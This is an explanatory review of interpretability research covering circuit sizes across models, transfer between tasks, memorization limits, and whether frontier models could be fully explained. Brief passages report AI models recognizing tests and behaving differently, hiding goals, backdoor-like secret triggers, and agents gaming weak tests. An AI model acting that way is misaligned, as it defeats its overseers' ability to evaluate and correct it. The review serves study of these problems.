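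The largest model's circuits have nearly six times as many edges as the smallest model's, but their share of the graph is one-eleventh as large. These edge counts treat the three reads of an attention head as one, so they are lower than counts that list each read separately.

The number of edges doesn't rise steadily with the number of parameters. Pythia-1B has smaller circuits than Pythia-160M, and Pythia-410M has the largest of all. This is partly because Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a different threshold for some models, with the strictest one for Pythia-410M. They also tried neighboring thresholds in the control condition, so the last column shows all five models at the same threshold.

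At that threshold, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have almost the same number of edges. They have the same number of layers and heads, but the larger model's residual stream is twice as wide. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B also have similar counts, although the larger has six times as many parameters. On this task, the count seems to depend on the number of heads and MLP blocks, and hardly at all on width. But each edge in a wider model carries a longer vector, so the same number of edges may contain more to explain.

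Circuits found with the same threshold can also differ in faithfulness, because the threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage. At a threshold of 0.00063, the circuit for Pythia-1.4B had a KL divergence of 0.50 from the full model, compared with 0.28 for Pythia-160M.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated part of the study using a subject-verb agreement task, with prompts like "The curtains near the scaffold". From the smallest model to the largest, the circuits had 30, 99, 133, 151 and 386 edges. The count rose with each larger model, but the threshold was loosest for the smallest model and strictest for the largest, which exaggerates the increase. The three middle models shared a threshold, and their edge counts rose by only about half while the number of parameters rose sixfold.

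Explanation size depended more on the task than on the model. Pythia-410M needed 27 times as many edges for copying as for agreement. The threshold was stricter for copying, and copying is a harder test because the model has to pick one word from its whole vocabulary instead of choosing between "is" and "are".

### More routes to the same answer

Larger models also gave less consistent circuits. Two circuits from different frequency bands shared 76% of the edges that appeared in either one in Pythia-70M, compared with 37% in Pythia-1.4B. This could mean that the larger model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

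To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges that appeared in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own. If they did something specific to rare words, they should have helped mainly on rare words. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from the search choosing among routes that work about equally well.

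The same method can detect when a model uses different components for two rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that the model used different components for the two rules, the circuits overlapped by only 21%, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

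The copying circuits aren't perfectly interchangeable, though. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but those found on more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were also larger, so they may include more of the components needed for both kinds of words.

Only 350 edges appeared in all 15 of Pythia-1.4B's circuits, compared with 268 for Pythia-70M. This stable part grew by less than a third, while the average circuit grew more than fivefold. But in Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. The model also needs some of the other edges, though perhaps no particular one is essential.

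A study that counts heads instead of edges could conclude that a larger model has a compact circuit when its list omits most of the connections the behavior depends on. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rises from about 12% to 97% when researchers keep every outgoing edge of each component in the common core, rather than only the edges the search selected. In Pythia-70M, the same change adds only 22 percentage points.

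The search method can also distort the trend. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges by averaged gradients instead of using ACDC, Pythia-70M needed 1.5 times as many edges as its own ACDC circuit to reach half of the full model's accuracy, and Pythia-1.4B needed five times as many as its own. The count therefore grew about 19-fold between the two models, compared with about sixfold under ACDC. So when a gradient-based count rises with model size, the rise may reflect a less effective search as well as a larger circuit.

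### Models with billions of parameters

Researchers have applied circuit methods to much larger models than these. Lieberum and colleagues (2023) studied the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and Bhaskar and colleagues (2024) trained on/off switches for edges in the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that in GPT-2 their method found circuits less than half the size of those from ACDC or attribution scores at equal faithfulness. The Chinchilla and CodeLlama studies show that a search is possible at this scale, but not how the number of components changes with model size when everything else stays the same.

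Tigges and colleagues (2024) compared IOI circuits in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the algorithm stayed the same across model sizes and during training, although individual components changed. If so, a description of the algorithm's steps could stay short even while the list of components grows.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) provide a more direct comparison in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They studied whether a model predicts a word for a person or a thing next. After "The victim was examined by the", it should be more likely to predict words like "doctor", and after "The victim was blinded by the", words like "storm". They measured the difference in average logit between over 400 nouns for people and over 400 nouns for inanimate things, and ranked edges by averaged gradients. The table lists the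 smallest circuit they tested that reached 85% faithfulness in each model, along with counts from other studies. A merged edge combines all the low-level edges between the same two components.

| Model | Task | Unit | Target | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Person or thing | Merged edge | 85% faithfulness | 1,342 | Punzo and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Person or thing | Merged edge | 85% faithfulness | 16,806 | Punzo and colleagues |
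| Gemma 3 4B | Person or thing | Merged edge | 85% faithfulness | 4,992 | Punzo and colleagues |
| Qwen 3 4B | Person or thing | Merged edge | 85% faithfulness | 12,017 | Punzo and colleagues |
| Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | Copying | Merged edge | 84–98% of accuracy | 409–3,581 | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
| Pythia, 70M to 1.4B | Agreement | Merged edge | About 90–94% of accuracy | 30–386 | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
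| GPT-2 small, further trained | IOI | Edge | 85% faithfulness | 1,000 | Elimadi |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement | MLP neuron at one position | Near 100% faithfulness | About 200 | Arora and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Agreement | Edge between neurons | Over 80% faithfulness | About 100,000 | Arora and colleagues |

The first four rows are comparable because they share the same task, unit, search and target. The Pythia counts are roughly comparable across models within each task. Comparing any other rows mixes a change of model with a change of unit or target. The two counts for Llama 3.1 8B differ 500-fold, far more than any difference between models in the table.

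Among the four comparable rows, the three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters are about 30 times the size of GPT-2 small and need 4 to 13 times as many edges. Size alone doesn't determine the count, since Llama, the 3-billion-parameter model, needs the most edges. Llama's count may be too high, though, because its circuit was already 92% faithful, and a smaller, untested one might have reached 85%. Gemma has the smallest circuit of the three larger models and only 8 attention heads per layer, compared with 24 in Llama and 32 in Qwen. Qwen has the second-largest circuit, but its 12,017 edges are only 1.74% of its graph, while the other three circuits take up 7% to 13% of theirs.

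Disabling the behavior did not take more edges in the larger models. When Punzo and colleagues ablated the 20 highest-ranked edges, faithfulness fell below 0.1 in all four models. Ablating other sets of 20 edges reduced it much less. The edge from the input to the first MLP block is among the most important, so the ablation probably stops information about the verb before it spreads through the network. That would explain why removing 20 edges is enough to disable the behavior, even though reproducing it takes thousands.

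These studies compare ordinary models, which differ in depth, width, training data and design. In Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, extra width made circuits smaller, so a larger model does not always need a larger circuit.

### When the task gets broader

A task can also be broadened, for example by extending IOI to passive sentences or to sentences with three people instead of two. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks and tested them in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each variant, they found a circuit with 5% of the model's edges and tested it on related variants of the same task.

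| Task | Pairs where both circuits transfer | Pairs where only one does | Pairs where neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to output the contents of a particular box. This task makes up 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect it. In sequence completion, which resembles the copying task in the Pythia study, every circuit transferred. How much a circuit has to grow with breadth may therefore depend on the task.

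Rai and colleagues counted a circuit as failing on a variant whenever it did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain, so some failures may be small, but others are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits for neighboring positions overlapped by 60% to 76%, and those for the first and eighth by 41%, which looks more like a gradual change than a switch between two separate mechanisms.

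Overlap is a poor guide to whether circuits will transfer. Circuit pairs that failed to transfer in either direction had a median overlap of 45%, higher than the 37% for the largely interchangeable copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B. The studies used different search methods, but the comparison shows that neither figure is enough to determine whether two circuits implement the same mechanism.

Punzo and colleagues found similar limits. They tested their circuits on sentences from another dataset, and also changed the expected answers from common nouns to names. With both changes, the full models were 84% to 94% accurate, but the circuits were only 5% to 52% accurate. When only the answers changed, the circuits were 69% to 89% accurate. The new circuits they found using the sentences with names as answers overlapped with the originals by roughly 40% to 70%.

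### Sharing between tasks

An account of many tasks could still be short if the tasks share components. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that the circuits for IOI and for naming an object's color in GPT-2 Medium shared about 78% of their attention heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that this comparison used whole heads and one circuit per task. Li and Subramani found that the same heads recur even across unrelated tasks, so high overlap between heads is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

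Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, measured how well the circuit for one task works on another, as well as how much the circuits overlap. The tasks were related predictions about gender, such as continuing "The sister is nice, isn't" with "she" or "The nurse identifies as" with "female". For each kind of prompt, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits for predicting words like "female" recovered an average of 77% of performance on other prompts that asked for such words, and 73% on prompts that asked for a pronoun. These tasks evidently share much of their circuitry, so one account could cover several of them with few additions. Veloso and Schütze note that the sharing has a practical drawback, since ablating neurons behind gender stereotypes also damages the model's handling of the gender of words like "sister".

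Even unrelated tasks may fit into one circuit of the same size. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity binding problems in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, again with 5% of the edges:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

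Neither of the separate circuits works on the other's task, but the mixed circuit is at least as good as either. It contains 43% of the edges from the addition circuit and 83% of those from the entity binding circuit. Since it loses nothing on addition, many edges in the original addition circuit were probably unnecessary. A fixed budget of 5% therefore can't show how much an explanation has to grow when a second task is added. The mixed circuit also shows that a faithful circuit may combine two largely unrelated mechanisms.

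### Does the total level off?

An account of the whole task will keep growing if each new variant brings its own edges, but will eventually stop if variants draw on a limited pool. Pairwise overlap can't distinguish these cases. Suppose every variant's circuit has 1,000 edges, and any two circuits share about 600 of them. The same 600 edges might appear in every circuit while the other 400 are always new, in which case the account grows by 400 edges with each variant. Or 200 edges might appear in every circuit while the other 800 come at random from a pool of 1,600, in which case the account can't exceed 1,800 edges.

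| Variants combined | Total edges if 400 are always new | Total edges if 800 come from a pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 5 | 2,600 | 1,750 |
| 10 | 4,600 | 1,798 |
| 20 | 8,600 | 1,800 |

The totals are the same after two variants but differ almost fivefold after 20. Pairwise overlap is 43% in both cases, close to the figure for circuits that failed to transfer in either direction.

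In real circuits, the total also grows because of noise in the search. Two circuits of equal size from the same frequency band in Pythia-1.4B would together have about 44% more edges than one alone, compared with 46% for two circuits from different bands. Almost all of the growth would therefore occur even if the type of input stayed the same.

A better measure than the merged total is the smallest single circuit that works for every variant. An experiment could use it as follows:

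1. Write 40 variants of one task, such as entity binding with different list lengths, positions and wordings. Put them in random order and set eight aside.
2. For the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 variants, search for the smallest circuit with at least 90% faithfulness on each variant, not just on average.
3. As a control, replace the 32 variants with 32 separate sets of prompts from a single variant, and repeat the search. Any growth here is due to sampling noise.
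4. Test each circuit on the eight variants that played no part in the search.
5. Repeat the experiment with several random seeds, in models that differ only in width and in models that differ only in depth.

If the circuit stops growing and works on the eight new variants, the task has a bounded set of components. If it keeps growing faster than the control and keeps failing on new variants, the model is adding special cases. The result could also be in between, with each doubling of the number of variants adding about the same number of edges. The circuit would then keep growing, but going from 32 variants to 1,024 would add only about as many edges as going from 1 to 32.

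The fifth step would separate the effects of size and breadth. A larger model might replace many special cases with one general procedure, so its circuit would start larger but level off sooner. Or it might learn more special cases, which would both raise its accuracy on unusual variants and lengthen the explanation. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B would be a good first pair to compare because they have the same training data and the same number of layers and heads.

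## Can these counts show whether a frontier model could be fully explained?

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, can write software, translate poems and answer questions about tax law. Circuit studies cover a few dozen narrow tasks, so anyone who wants to know whether researchers could explain everything such a model does has to extrapolate. The simplest extrapolation multiplies four quantities:

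total work = number of behaviors × cost of each × share that is new × accuracy multiplier

The share that is new is the part of each explanation that researchers can't reuse from earlier ones. The accuracy multiplier is how many times more work an accurate enough account takes than a rough one.

### Two illustrative totals

Published estimates give a rough range for some of these quantities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects a model to contain millions of circuits and writes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts (*The Urgency of Interpretability*, 2025). Gao says that a day's work is often enough to fully understand a circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse models (*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, 2025), but Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that explaining how Chinchilla performs one task took months (*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*,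 2025).

The pessimistic case below takes its accuracy factor from Elimadi's standard model, which needed 16 times as many edges for 95% faithfulness as for 85%, and assumes that the work grows in proportion to the number of edges. The two values for the share that is new are guesses.

| Premise | Optimistic case | Pessimistic case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of behaviors | 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000-fold |
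| Cost of a rough account | 1 day | 100 days | 100-fold |
| Share that is new | 1% | 90% | 90-fold |
| Accuracy multiplier | 1 | 16 | 16-fold |
| Total | 10,000 person-days | 1.44 trillion person-days | 144 million-fold |

At 220 working days a year, the optimistic total is about 45 person-years, which one research team could manage. The pessimistic total is about 6.5 billion person-years.

The number of behaviors has the largest effect in this table, but only because each case assumes that a fixed share of the work on each added behavior is new. Suppose instead that the second behavior takes half as much new work as the first, the third takes a third as much, and so on. A billion behaviors would then take about 21 times as much work as one. With the pessimistic effort estimate and accuracy multiplier, the total would be about 34,000 person-days, or 155 person-years. This change makes the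 pessimistic total 42 million times smaller, so the result depends most on how much work the explanations share.

Behaviors also have no natural unit. We could count IOI as one behavior or treat each order of the names as a separate one. Splitting behaviors more finely raises their number but lowers the share of each that is new, so neither figure means much without the other.

Sharing is also the premise with the least evidence. Rai and colleagues compared 32 variants of four tasks, far too few to show whether the new share keeps falling over millions of behaviors. A commenter on Gao's post suggests that every small region of the data may have its own explanation, with no explanation covering them all. If so, the new share might never fall much.

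The accuracy multiplier could also be far higher than 16, especially for long tasks. If an account predicts each of a model's steps correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will predict all the steps of a 100-step task correctly only about 37% of the time.

### A floor set by stored facts

A complete account can't be shorter than the arbitrary information the model stores, however much the explanations share. Suppose a model has memorized random seven-digit phone numbers for a million people. Each number contains about 23 bits (log₂ 10,000,000), so together they contain about 23 million bits. An account that lets a reader predict all of the model's answers must contain at least that much information. If it were shorter, we could use it to compress the numbers, but random numbers can't be compressed.

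Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much of this kind of information a model can hold. They trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits. They then calculated:

bits memorized = bits in the data − bits needed to encode the data using the model's predictions

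Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so a model can compress them only by memorizing them. As Morris and colleagues added data, the number of bits memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is roughly 600 million words of plain text at one byte per character, which would take a person about 20 years to read full-time.

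The weights would take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so an account of even a model filled to capacity might be much shorter than they are. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The table shows that the estimate depends on the experiment. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports Allen-Zhu and Li's results for synthetic biographies. The last row comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which applied the method of Morris and colleagues to another family of transformers.

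| Data | Bits per parameter | Capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
| Synthetic biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2 GB |
| Synthetic biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 1 GB |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 0.8 GB |

These figures estimate how much arbitrary information a model could store if it had nothing else to learn. The floor depends on how much a real model actually stores, which none of them measures. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained on random tokens had about 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to a model with 8 billion means extrapolating 400-fold. Their figure is also a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

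Real text has patterns, and learning them is often more useful than memorizing examples. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, the models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they memorized less about particular passages and learned more about general patterns. The 8-billion-parameter model they mention was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its capacity would be about 0.002 bits per token.

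Even the measurements on web text don't give the minimum size of a complete account of the model. They count information as memorized only if a reference model, trained on more data, doesn't have it. A widely known fact, such as the capital of France, therefore counts as general knowledge, although a complete account would have to include it.

The floor also depends on what the reader already has. A reader with an encyclopedia needs to know only which entries the model has learned and where it is wrong. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters. A reader who already has the database needs only one bit per fact to record whether a model has memorized it.

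### Facts and the machinery that retrieves them

A model might retrieve a million facts in the same way, just as one sentence of instructions covers every entry in a phone book. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites research suggesting that MLP layers work as key-value memories, in which one part recognizes a subject and another supplies the associated information. Researchers could describe such a mechanism once, however many facts it retrieves. The floor applies to the list of facts, so it places almost no constraint on how long a description of the mechanism has to be.

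Someone who wants to know how a model decides whether to refuse a request may need only the machinery, not the list of individual facts. But a description without the list could miss a secret phrase that makes the model misbehave, because the phrase is an arbitrary fact that an account of how the model retrieves facts in general wouldn't include.

The line between machinery and stored facts isn't always clear. The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic each cover many problems, but a rule that covers only three cases is hardly different from three stored facts. If a model has many such rules, the description of its machinery could be long too.

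### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, researchers may not be able to find it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study this problem for networks made of MLP layers. They ask whether some circuit with at most a given number of neurons produces the same output as the full network when all other neurons are removed. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible circuits, too many to check one by one.

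For a single input, Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. Running a proposed circuit is a quick way to check it, but no known method can always find one in a reasonable time as networks grow. If the circuit has to work on every possible input, the problem belongs to an even harder class, because checking a proposed circuit is also hard. The problem doesn't become easy if we limit the number of layers or accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest.

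Adolfi and colleagues also describe an easier goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behavior and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to the circuit. One can be found by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last neuron removed, which is essential because the circuit fails without it. This takes at most one test per neuron, but the circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons. They think this is why methods like ACDC, which also discard components one by one, find useful circuits that aren't the smallest.

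These results weaken both the pessimistic and the optimistic extrapolations. If researchers can't find the smallest circuits, large counts don't rule out short explanations, although nobody can use an explanation that can't be found.

The proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, but that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. For single inputs, they suggest using solvers that already work well on other NP-complete problems. A complete account also doesn't have to consist of the smallest possible circuits.

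### Is complete reverse engineering worth attempting?

Gao argues that trying to fully explain a model is worthwhile, although he concedes that it may be impossible. He compares it to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions about a program at once, while printing a few values reveals only a little at a time. Such an explanation matters most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behavior, for example when a model might be hiding its real goals. He also expects that understanding why a safety method works will remain useful for future models, which may be very different from current ones.

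Gao measures progress by the strictness of the tests an explanation can pass. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests, which he sees as leaving plenty of room for improvement. A skeptic in an earlier dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, argued that explanations account for so little of models' performance that the field is probably far from ambitious success. A score of zero is consistent with both views and provides no rate of progress to extrapolate from.

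His next goal is an interpretable version of GPT-1, which could teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. But he notes that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated. So a day's work per behavior is probably too low an estimate, even for the sparse models.

ARC, the nonprofit that developed surprise accounting, wants researchers to start with much smaller models. Its *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC argues that models with a few hundred parameters probably have to become easy to understand before anyone can fully understand one with billions.

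*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims for complete reverse engineering. SAE errors show no sign of going away, and self-repair makes ablation results hard to interpret. Models now work over many turns and use tools, so there is much more computation to explain. Models designed to be interpretable would avoid some of these problems, but Nanda and colleagues see no sign that such models will become cheap enough to replace frontier models. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Wiblin summarizes Nanda's view as "probably dead" for the field's most ambitious vision.

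Nanda and colleagues' strongest argument is that incomplete understanding is already useful. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not work better. Nanda and colleagues therefore call complete reverse engineering "one bet among several" and want to judge it by its results on practical tasks.

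*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects to that standard. It argues that because studying a model's internals takes extra work and has to compete with methods that skip it, researchers will keep whatever improves the score, whether or not it explains anything. But Nanda and colleagues also accept tasks that test understanding, such as finding a goal that other researchers secretly trained into a model, so the objection applies mainly to how people choose tasks.

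Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should assume that mechanistic interpretability won't succeed. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They doubt that a paragraph could capture the behavior of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph could, they argue, the model could probably be much smaller. Shortening an explanation also leaves out rare cases, where dangerous failures often occur.

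The information floor supports their view that a paragraph can't explain a whole model. A paragraph might still explain a single behavior, because that explanation can leave out most of what the model stores. Their point about rare cases is stronger, and it fits the long tails of small contributions in circuit counts.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to skeptics by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed and built them and they are closed and deterministic. He notes that biologists aren't deterred by their harder task. His argument is a good reason to expect experiments on networks to be easy to run and precise, but it doesn't show that the resulting explanation would be short.

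Amodei is more optimistic, but his goal is less demanding. He compares it to an MRI scan that reveals most of a model's problems, and he would "bet strongly" on reaching it within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's own target is to reliably detect most problems by 2027. When he wrote, its researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, or about 3% of a billion. A scan could work without the other 97% if the features that matter for safety are among those already found. His forecast could therefore be right even if a complete account is impossible.

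### What automated researchers would change

AI systems already do some of this work. Amodei describes using them to label features, and Nanda and colleagues say that agents can now carry out some investigations. Suppose a million agents, each as fast as ten people, could divide the work perfectly. They would finish the optimistic case in under two minutes. The pessimistic case would take them almost 400 years, but if the share of new work fell with each behavior, they would need about five minutes.

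So automation could remove human labor as the main limit on producing explanations, but it can't shorten them below the information floor or make NP-complete problems easy. If the agents optimize a weak test, they will produce wrong explanations that pass it, much as Drori's pruning found a circuit for a rule the model had never learned.

People would also still have to read some of the account, though they could ask the agents a question and read only the part that bears on it. A commenter on Gao's post argues that this isn't enough, because a fully reliable answer requires showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model would change it. An agent could check the rest of the model, but then people would have to trust the agent.

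Researchers could test that trust without reading the whole account. One team could train a rare behavior into a model, as in the experiments with secret goals, and see whether the agents report it without being told it exists. Success on many such tests would be good evidence that the agents catch behaviors of that kind, but weaker evidence that they catch behaviors that arise in ordinary training.
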